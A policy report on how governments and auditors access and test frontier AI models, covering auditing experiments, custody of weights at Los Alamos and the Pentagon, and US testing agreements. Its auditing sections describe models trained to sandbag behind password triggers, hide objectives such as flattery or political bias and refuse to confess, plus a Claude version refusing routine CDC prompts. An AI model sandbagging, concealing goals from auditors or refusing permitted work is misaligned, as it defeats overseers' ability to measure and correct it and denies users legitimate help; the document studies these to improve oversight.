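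The false alarms were just as serious. Yew was a copy of a trusted reference model that the blue team had, plus extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew was larger, the team expected it to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for deceit. A software agent that analysed the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

Probes did better than prompts on Cedar. Cedar's deception scores on the probes were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team could not establish what the probes were detecting. It relied instead mainly on prompting, which misled it.

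In the second phase, the team trained suspected models on a single correct solution from a stronger model and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which made it clear that the model had been sandbagging. The team had no time to train Yew, so its suspicion of that model stayed at 95%. Oak also shows why time should count as a dimension of access. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking tasks, the only ones on which it sandbagged, and wrongly lowered its suspicion of the model. Later analysis found that the training would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by 35 percentage points.

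The password, however, raised it by only 13 points, so fine-tuning can exaggerate how much a model was hiding. Fine-tuning also raised the score of Baobab, which was not hiding any ability, by 10 points on a science test. It was better at bringing out a model's full ability than at proving that the model had concealed it. That may be enough for an examiner who wants to know what a model can do, provided someone can supply a correct solution. Correct solutions will be harder to supply for tasks at or beyond the limit of what people and other models can do.

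Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, five of which were in a trial round, cannot give a reliable detection rate. Passwords may also be easier to override than a model's own reasons for sandbagging. But the red team had trained the models directly to sandbag, so they never had to reason about it in writing. A model that planned its own deception might leave more evidence.

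### Searching for an unknown behaviour

Besides testing for a specific problem such as sandbagging, an examiner may need to find out whether a model has a troubling tendency that nobody has named. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had different access, but with one model and four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The test also included no harmless decoys like Maple or Yew, so it could not show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a harmless model.

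Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each version learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrated it or from documents that described it. The researchers then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

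The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the target model's internals. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than chat, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all.

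Tools that read or altered activations were less effective. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

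The internal tools did better in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, pointed the agent to the subject and raised the count to eight. A tool that describes activations in plain language raised it to 14, but the agent reached 15 with the better prompting tools.

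Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent discovered this by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue. No internal tool helped it find the behavior.

These results are consistent with the experiments on fine-tuning. None of the tools in the benchmark retrained the target, so the benchmark didn't test the technique that had done best elsewhere. The tasks also differ. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that an examiner already has a test for, but an examiner who doesn't know what to look for needs a good guess, and a wide range of prompts may produce one more readily than a long list of activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use even good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming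 tests, the autoencoder picked out features about programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

The benchmark probably overstates how well every tool works, since an examiner could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model tested had something to find. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. "Black-box" access here also includes more than an ordinary user gets. Most chat products don't let users have the model continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation, so outsiders would still have to ask the developer for an interface that does.

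### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box access are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", a stronger claim than that such access is the necessary minimum. They contrast a black-box audit with an audit of human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices while the auditor watched.

Cedar is a counterexample, because it behaved one way for the examiners and another way for anyone with the password. A model that recognises tests could also behave differently during them without anyone having planned it. A developer could also submit one version for the audit and sell another. Cen and Alur themselves leave to future work the problem of how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. Their narrower argument for preferring outputs to training data as evidence still holds, since the same data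 can produce models that behave quite differently.

Much of the remaining disagreement with Casper and colleagues comes down to what the auditor wants to know. Cen and Alur write an audit requirement as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g measures how far it exceeds a limit. For a hiring tool, the requirement might be that the rates at which it selects two groups differ by no more than η:

g(f) = | rate for group 1 − rate for group 2 | − η

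An auditor can estimate both rates by running the tool on a representative sample of applicants, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. New York City's law on automated hiring tools asks for audits of roughly this kind, and Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access. For the worst harm that a system could cause over a set of inputs S, the requirement looks different:

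g(f) = max over x in S of ℓ(f(x), x) − η

Here ℓ measures the harm in the answer to x. The worst answer from a million tested inputs gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If S contains every possible prompt, no practical number of harmless answers shows that the requirement holds. Casper and colleagues mostly address this kind of question, since they write about backdoors, dormant abilities and ways around safeguards.

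The experiments support the case for fine-tuning access. In Che and colleagues' study, prompting failed to reveal most of the suppressed knowledge, and in the UK AISI game the blue team caught Cedar only after the team was able to train the models. The case for reading a model's internals is weaker so far. Probes detected Cedar, but the examiners didn't trust them enough to act on them, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did better with well-organised prompting. More capable agents may close that gap.

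The burden of proof also matters. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, finding nothing leaves that presumption in place, so the developer benefits from revealing little. Cen and Alur point out that presuming a system doesn't comply until the evidence shows otherwise gives the developer a reason to reveal more. That standard would be hard to meet for worst-case harms, because even an auditor who can use gradients and fine-tuning cannot prove that no dangerous input exists.

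### What a controlled interface can supply

None of these techniques requires the examiner to hold a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues list 15 things an examiner might do. Ten of them, from running a standard test to fine-tuning, can be done through an interface to a model on the developer's servers. Four others depend on documents, data or source code, and the last is copying the weights.

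An examiner uses such an interface to send a prompt, a set of training examples or a small program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the answers, probabilities or activations. For fine-tuning, the servers create a modified copy of the model that the examiner can test, and both versions stay on those servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that examiners could instead work at the developer's premises.

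The UK AISI game shows that a copy of a model's weights is of little use without permission and time to work with it. The blue team had the weights of all five models from the start, but the rules forbade training and the use of gradients during the first phase. An interface offering only fine-tuning would have helped the team more with Cedar than the weights did.

The developer has to build and staff the interface, which protects the model only partially. Someone who collects enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce this risk, the developer can limit how much each examiner extracts and keep a record of the requests.

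A developer could use that record to train the next model to handle the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. A security agency may also need to keep its questions secret. The examiner also depends on the developer to keep the model available, and may be unable to repeat a test after the developer has replaced it.

An examiner with a copy of the model's weights can test it in private and repeat the tests years later. But neither a copy nor an ordinary interface proves that the examiner is testing the version the public uses. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer designed so that even its operator can't read their contents, may help keep the tests private and show which version is in public use.

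### What even full access to the weights leaves out

The rate at which a deployed system causes harm depends on more than the model. In simplified form:

r = Σ p(x) × h(x) × (1 − c(x))

The sum is over types of request x, where p(x) is the share of real requests of that type, h(x) is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, and c(x) is the chance that a filter stops it. An examiner with the weights can estimate h(x), but c(x) depends on the filters, and p(x) can be learned only from records of use.

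Suppose a model answers one type of request harmfully 20% of the time and no filter catches the harmful answers. If one request in 100,000 is of that type, there will be two harmful answers per million requests, but if it is one in 100, there will be 2,000. An examiner could measure the 20% perfectly and still be wrong about the scale of the problem by a factor of a thousand. Similarly, tests can establish the favouritism in Sheshadri and colleagues' model, which praised Anthropic's researchers, but only logs could show how many users say they work at Anthropic.

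Even h(x) depends on the software around the model. Oak's password was the layout of its tool descriptions. It underperformed when they were indented by the usual four spaces and showed its full ability when they were indented by two. Two evaluators with identical weights could therefore have reached different conclusions because their software formatted the descriptions differently. The red team had planted that quirk, but ordinary agent software can also change a model's performance considerably. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to see the system prompt, the tools, the settings and, at AL3, the design of the agent software.

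Charnock and colleagues' access levels still don't include records of what users ask or what agents do. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, for which such records may seem unnecessary. An evaluator with everything in AL3 would know the model, its filters and its configuration in detail, but would have to guess at p(x), the distribution of inputs the model receives in deployment.

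## When a government holds the weights

Several US government bodies already run advanced AI models on their own or their contractors' computers, mostly to use the models rather than to examine them. Running a model gives an agency a record of real requests, which the weights alone don't provide. But those requests come from the agency's own staff, so it still learns nothing about how everyone else uses the model.

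Officials who use a model want it to be fast, available and willing to answer, while examiners who oversee it want permission to retrain it, versions with fewer safeguards, the developer's documents and enough time. A contract that provides for one purpose may not provide for the other, even if the weights are stored in a government building.

### What custody involves

Moving the weights is the easy part. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the general name for a model's learned numbers), at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second, the transfer time is:

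t = (1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds

That is 2 hours and 20 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the size and the time both double.

Running the model is a much larger burden. If each specialised chip has 100 gigabytes of fast memory, the weights alone would fill 11 chips, and the conversations would need more memory. If the model uses every weight for every token, the chips must read all 1.05 terabytes for each one. Eleven chips that each read 4 terabytes a second could produce about 42 tokens a second for a single user. Real systems do better because they serve many users in one pass and many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Still, an agency with thousands of staff would need many such groups of chips.

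Examiners may need more hardware than users do, because they may need to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning did more than any other technique to uncover hidden abilities in the experiments described earlier. A common way of fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to hold gradients and other working numbers as well as the weights. For this model that comes to 16.8 terabytes, which would take 168 of the same chips. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less memory.

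A supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now lasts three to five years, down from five or six, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The US testing centre, which has $10 million a year, could rent chips from a cloud company instead. But then the weights would be stored on that company's computers, and the government would have to trust the company's security as well as its own.

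A custodian also needs engineers who can keep the model running, as well as the developer's software and settings. Without these, the same weights may run slowly or behave differently, as Oak did when the layout of its tool descriptions changed. The custodian must also obtain, install and test each new version. An agency that skips this work can still test its old model years later, but that model will differ more and more from the one the public is using.

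### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, belongs to the US Department of Energy. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Scientists from Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

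In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was o3 and that it was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 without accelerators.

Vox reported that in May 2025, OpenAI's representatives arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, and its scientists use the model from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT. The briefcases appear only in Vox's account, but they are consistent with the laboratory's announcement that it would "install" the models on Venado.

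OpenAI's original list of purposes covered basic science, disease, cybersecurity, the power grid and the detection of biological threats, as well as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. After the move to the classified network, the laboratory said the machine's tasks included studying plutonium ageing and safeguarding against biological threats. Vox reported that the move cut off some unclassified research, and that the laboratory wanted to use the system for weapons work, including simulations of how a weapon would respond to stress.

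The laboratory therefore holds the weights in order to use the model. The only supervision the agreement provides is OpenAI's supervision of the government. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, as well as safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Neither announcement mentions a right for the laboratory to retrain o3 or study its internals.

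Los Alamos has also helped to evaluate OpenAI's models in a separate project. Its researchers planned an experiment to measure how much GPT-4o, an earlier model, helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe laboratory procedure. In work that used *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, the laboratory found that AI could help novices perform complex biological experiments, for good or bad purposes. These studies focused on what people achieved in the lab with a model's help, which examiners can measure without holding the weights.

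In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) set out plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, in addition to Venado. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other is for less secret science, partly to replace what researchers lost when Venado moved to a classified network.

### What Anthropic can see at the Pentagon

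Anthropic supplies national security agencies with versions of its Claude models called Claude Gov. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, uses Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis and simulation.

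The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in response.

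The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reported. Anthropic replied in an appeals court filing that it had no visibility into the deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in March, the government conceded that it had no evidence the company could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, but said an audit was under way, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported.

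The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went in Anthropic's favour on most of its claims. It covers each part of the deployed system:

| Part of the system | What Anthropic can see or do |
|---|---|
| The model | Supply it to the Pentagon or a main contractor; after that, it cannot access, alter or shut it down |
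| Prompts | It cannot see them |
| Monitoring | A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything |
| Usage rules | They bind the Pentagon by contract only; Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them |
| New versions | Train and offer a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it |

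Most of this comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had a strong incentive to stress how little the company controls. But the Pentagon had access to its own systems and offered nothing to rebut him. Its lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

Two incidents show how a developer learns about the use of its model when it has no logs. Anthropic did not get its information by monitoring the system in either case. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic heard of the problem and worked with the agency and its contractors to fix it. In the other case, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon took the question as a sign of hostility, although Anthropic's chief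 executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

By the summer, the government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. The District Court found no reason to suspect the company of planning this, and noted that many suppliers of defence software could do the same. It did not have to decide whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a poisoned model. The court described tests that use prompts imitating real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of other models and of people. Such black-box testing could easily miss a behaviour with a hidden trigger. In the UK AISI game, the blue team misjudged Cedar until it could retrain the model. If the Pentagon's contracts let it fine-tune new versions and study their activations, it could search more thoroughly for hidden triggers, but could not rule out every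 one.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's description in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the filters around them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI said this would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines, which include using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

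If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see and change much more than Anthropic can. OpenAI would also have some of the control that the Pentagon had said it feared Anthropic having, because a company that updates the filters can affect what the system does during an operation. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a press report that the government submitted to the court. He was writing about a rival that had just won the work, and no outsider has published a test of the filters.

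The choice affects the government's secrets as well as the developer's rules. Filters have to process prompts, some of which concern military plans, so the more the developer can check, the more it, or at least its cleared staff, may learn about those plans. Los Alamos restricted such checks the most by putting the model on a machine with no outside connection.

### When anyone can download the model

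A government needs no agreement to get a model's weights if the developer has published them. The US testing centre has evaluated Chinese models with published weights from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi series, as well as GLM-5.2. Its staff have full white-box access and can test in private, and other researchers can check the results on the same files. Anyone can also retrain these models, so their refusal training offers little protection against a determined user.

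Yet nobody sees all the use. DeepSeek has the traffic on its own app, a cloud company that hosts the same model may have its customers' traffic, and someone who runs a copy on a private machine may keep no records. Suppose an examiner has complete logs from one host that handles a share s of all requests, and finds that a fraction r of them ask for help with hacking. The fraction R across all users could then lie anywhere in this range:

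s × r ≤ R ≤ s × r + (1 − s)

If the logs cover 20% of requests and one in 1,000 of those is such a request, R is somewhere between 0.02% and about 80%. The upper end is implausible, but the logs don't rule it out. It also isn't safe to assume that the other 80% of requests look the same, since people with something to hide have a reason to avoid hosts that keep logs.

The copies also diverge. One host adds filters, another writes a system prompt, and a hobbyist removes the refusals and publishes the result under a new name. Testing the original file doesn't show exactly how any of these systems behaves, or how the developer's own app does. If the examiner finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one.

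### An extra copy to steal

For a closed model, every copy in government hands gives thieves another target. If the yearly chance of theft is q₁ at the developer and q₂ at the agency, and the two are independent, the chance that someone steals the weights from at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

If, for illustration, the risk is 2% for the developer's copy and 1% for the agency's, the total is 2.98%. If the agency's figure were 10%, the total would be 11.8%. A government copy therefore adds little risk if it is well guarded, but can outweigh all the developer's precautions if it is not. The total cannot fall below the developer's 2%, however careful the agency is.

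The protection that weights need depends on who might want them. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level one should stop amateurs; level two, opportunistic professional hackers; level three, criminal syndicates and insiders; level four, routine operations by leading state hacking agencies; and level five, those agencies' highest-priority operations. RAND warned that if AI systems improve quickly, adequate security will require much larger investments, which should begin at once.

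An agency can lock a drive containing model weights in a safe, but running the model requires loading them into the memory of computers that administrators maintain, which makes them harder to protect. Los Alamos already guards nuclear secrets on closed networks and has staff experienced in this work, so it is a much better place to keep weights than an office at a small civilian agency. This creates a problem for oversight, because the agencies best able to secure weights tend to be those with the strongest interest in using them.

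### When the custodian is also the user

A government with a copy of the weights and the staff to retrain the model can remove its refusals and run it where the developer cannot see it. The Anthropic case shows that little would prevent this. The company's rules for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and the two remaining bans were only written promises.

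Anthropic argued for keeping its restrictions partly because it considered lethal autonomous warfare beyond what Claude could safely do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it assumes that someone can tell when the military breaks the law, and a supplier can't do that without logs of how its model is used.

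Refusals built into the model are also a weak check. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents, released after The Intercept sued, in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This is not evidence of misuse, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives or disease is of little use to an army or a health agency, as the Centers for Disease Control found. But reducing refusals also removes some of the protection they provide against an unlawful order.

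A different conflict arises when one agency both tests a model and exploits it. Suppose its examiners find that a model can break into a common type of server. A body concerned only with safety would warn the server's maker and the model's developer, but an intelligence service might prefer to keep the method for itself. It might also withhold a jailbreak it found in a model that foreign officials use. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and helps test advanced models, had reportedly begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026. Such agencies often know the most about hacking, so excluding them would weaken the tests. A fixed deadline for reporting faults, with a civilian body that receives the findings at the same time, would at least make the findings harder to withhold.

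### Limits that could make custody safer

Purpose limits would say who may use the weights, for what, and whether they may retrain the model. The limits would mean little unless someone other than the user checked compliance. The Pentagon's version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, but an inspector general or a congressional committee with clearances could, and could then ask to see the prompts with the highest scores. The scores would not cover a model that officials had altered and moved to another system.

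A government can promise to delete a model's weights, but deletion is hard to prove because copies may survive in backups, in fine-tuned versions or on a drive that nobody listed. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, before a judge blocked the underlying designation. That deadline may have been realistic for tools spread across such a large organisation, but Anthropic would have had no way to check the result. Deletion is more believable when a few named people bring numbered drives into one closed room, test the model there and destroy the drives in front of the developer's staff.

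Most oversight is easier if the weights stay with the developer and examiners work on its premises or through a controlled interface. This avoids creating a second copy that someone could steal or misuse, and the developer supplies the chips, but it makes the examiners dependent on the developer.

Testing a model on its developer's servers is most limiting when the questions are secret. Officials who want to know whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon cannot type classified details into a company's servers, or judge the answers in front of staff without clearances. Lending the weights to a laboratory such as Los Alamos would suit that test, because the laboratory has the experts, the computers and a closed network. OpenAI has already delivered weights there in a briefcase.

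## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

Under voluntary agreements with developers, the American and British governments test closed models, often before release, and tell the developers what they find. None of the public documents on the American agreements says that a developer hands over its weights. The first agreements date from August 2024, and five companies had signed one by May 2026. In June 2026 an executive order added a second route for testing hacking ability, led by the security agencies. The White House has not published the rules for this route.

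### From two companies to five

In August 2024, the US testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not cover the other leading developers.

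The centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Anthropic had unveiled its Mythos model a month before, and according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, the model's hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington.

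NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms. CAISI may test a model before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and TRAINS, a task force of government specialists, gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

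By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. NIST did not list the models or the time it spent on each, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations were thorough studies rather than quick checks.

NIST's announcement covers testing after release, but it doesn't mention logs, customer records or figures on how often filters fire. Those records would help show how a system is being used.

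Microsoft gave more detail than the other two companies. It said it would work with government scientists to probe for unexpected behaviour and to build shared datasets and procedures for testing its models. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said the centre brings technical, scientific and national security expertise to tests that the company already runs itself (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, CNN). Google declined to comment further on its agreement, and xAI did not respond.

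### What the developers hand over

NIST wrote that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean giving CAISI a copy of the weights or an account on the developer's servers. The June executive order uses the word "access" and does not mention weights.

Classified testing is the best reason to suspect that governments sometimes receive copies of model weights. A computer with no outside connection cannot send prompts to a company's servers, so the model has to be on the closed network. But this need not involve a new transfer, because some models were already on such networks. Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and OpenAI's o3 was running at Los Alamos. The developer, rather than the government, could also run the test on a classified cloud service.

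The NSA, which has a leading role in the newer scheme, has also left the matter open. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the agency's access could take the form of a company-hosted service or a model installed in a government-controlled environment, among other forms. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the unpublished rules based on accounts from people briefed on them. During the government's review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Axios did not report whose environments or employees these would be. If they are the developer's, the rule is a security requirement for the company's own copy, and no copy would go to the government.

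It would be more useful to know what the examiners may do with a model. NIST does not mention access to activations or fine-tuning, and fine-tuning was the most effective way to bring out hidden abilities in the experiments described earlier.

### Executive Order 14409 from its text

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for testing advanced models. CISA protects civilian government networks. NIST, the testing centre's parent, has only a consulting role.

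| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold | The three bodies, consulting others | The tasks and the score that counts |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | How much access the decision requires, and whether a developer can contest it |
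| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer, if it takes part | The form of access, and what follows a worrying result |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early | The developer and the government together | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
| Release the model | The developer | Nothing in the order lets the government forbid it |

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, and public release may come later still. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply. A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues ask for at AL1, their lowest level of access.

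The order defines a covered model entirely by its score on the benchmark, which makes the quality of the test decisive. Write a for the model's true hacking ability, g for the part of it that the examiners fail to bring out, and τ for the threshold. The examiners measure

s = a − g

and the model counts as covered if s ≥ τ. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model's true ability is 70. If the examiners miss 15 points because the model refuses some tasks or their agent software is poor, they record 55, and the model escapes the 30-day review. The order provides for access to models that the NSA has already designated, but it does not say what the agency gets beforehand, when it has to make this measurement.

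The benchmark covers only hacking. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, although the centre's agreements concern national security more broadly and could still cover it. The definition is also based on what a model can do, not how it behaves.

The order's section on testing states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A writer for Just Security argued that this clause conceded little, because the administration would have needed statutory authority to impose such a requirement, and the order cites none. The order creates no rights enforceable in court and relies on money that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers that it was unclear who would supply the resources for the benchmark.

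### The unpublished framework

The 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August an official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the document with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended, that uninvited companies knew nothing of the document's contents, and that the administration had no plans to publish it.

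According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the White House did not let even the companies in the room scan or photograph the text, and they were working largely from memory. One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

The public knows about the framework from such accounts. They describe a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but they don't clearly define the last two criteria. This description is broader than the hacking threshold in the order, though the sources may have simplified it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews. The framework excludes models with published weights and states that it is not intended to restrict them after release. Developers of less advanced systems will probably fall outside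 it too. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

Officials encouraged the companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the public product. But a developer that has finished training and announced a release date has little time to fix any problems the examiners find, and a strong reason not to postpone.

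More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued in federal court in Washington, according to Berg (2026) in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It sought the rules, the names of the participants and the terms on which they take part, and asked the court to order their release by the end of September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

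The government answered on 30 October. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the little-known site Bot Mutiny, cites the government's letter and reports that the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

Oddly, the October letter withholds the framework under Exemption 1, which protects classified information, along with two other exemptions. In August, Constantin had described the framework as unclassified, and a White House spokesperson had defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps a few passages are classified, or someone classified the document after the meeting. A judge could examine it privately and decide whether the exemption applies.

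The position still had not changed by December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the deadlines the administration announced that month belong to the White House Accord, a separate voluntary pact on companies' internal controls.

### Pressure outside the framework

The administration started restricting individual models before the framework existed. About a week after the order, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban. Accounts of its scope differ. PYMNTS described export controls on both Fable and Mythos 5 that blocked the release, while the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable. Anthropic has since put the successor, Fable 5.1, on general sale.

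Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Three weeks later, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government was choosing the early users of both companies' models. Constantin (2026) relayed the story in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Anthropic had previously picked the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI had picked the members of a similar programme, Daybreak. Both lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary.

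Under the order, developers and the government choose partners together. A government veto is compatible with that wording, but it leaves developers with much less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. When Trump signed the order, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would create an involuntary approval system in practice, and the foundation thought the events of June had proved it right. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called the finished framework voluntary "in name only". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed the government's failure to hire experts in advance.

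These episodes all predate the finished framework, so they are poor evidence of how it works. They do show what a developer might fear if it declined to take part. The order adds no penalty for refusing, but companies will consider that the government is an important customer and can restrict exports under older laws.

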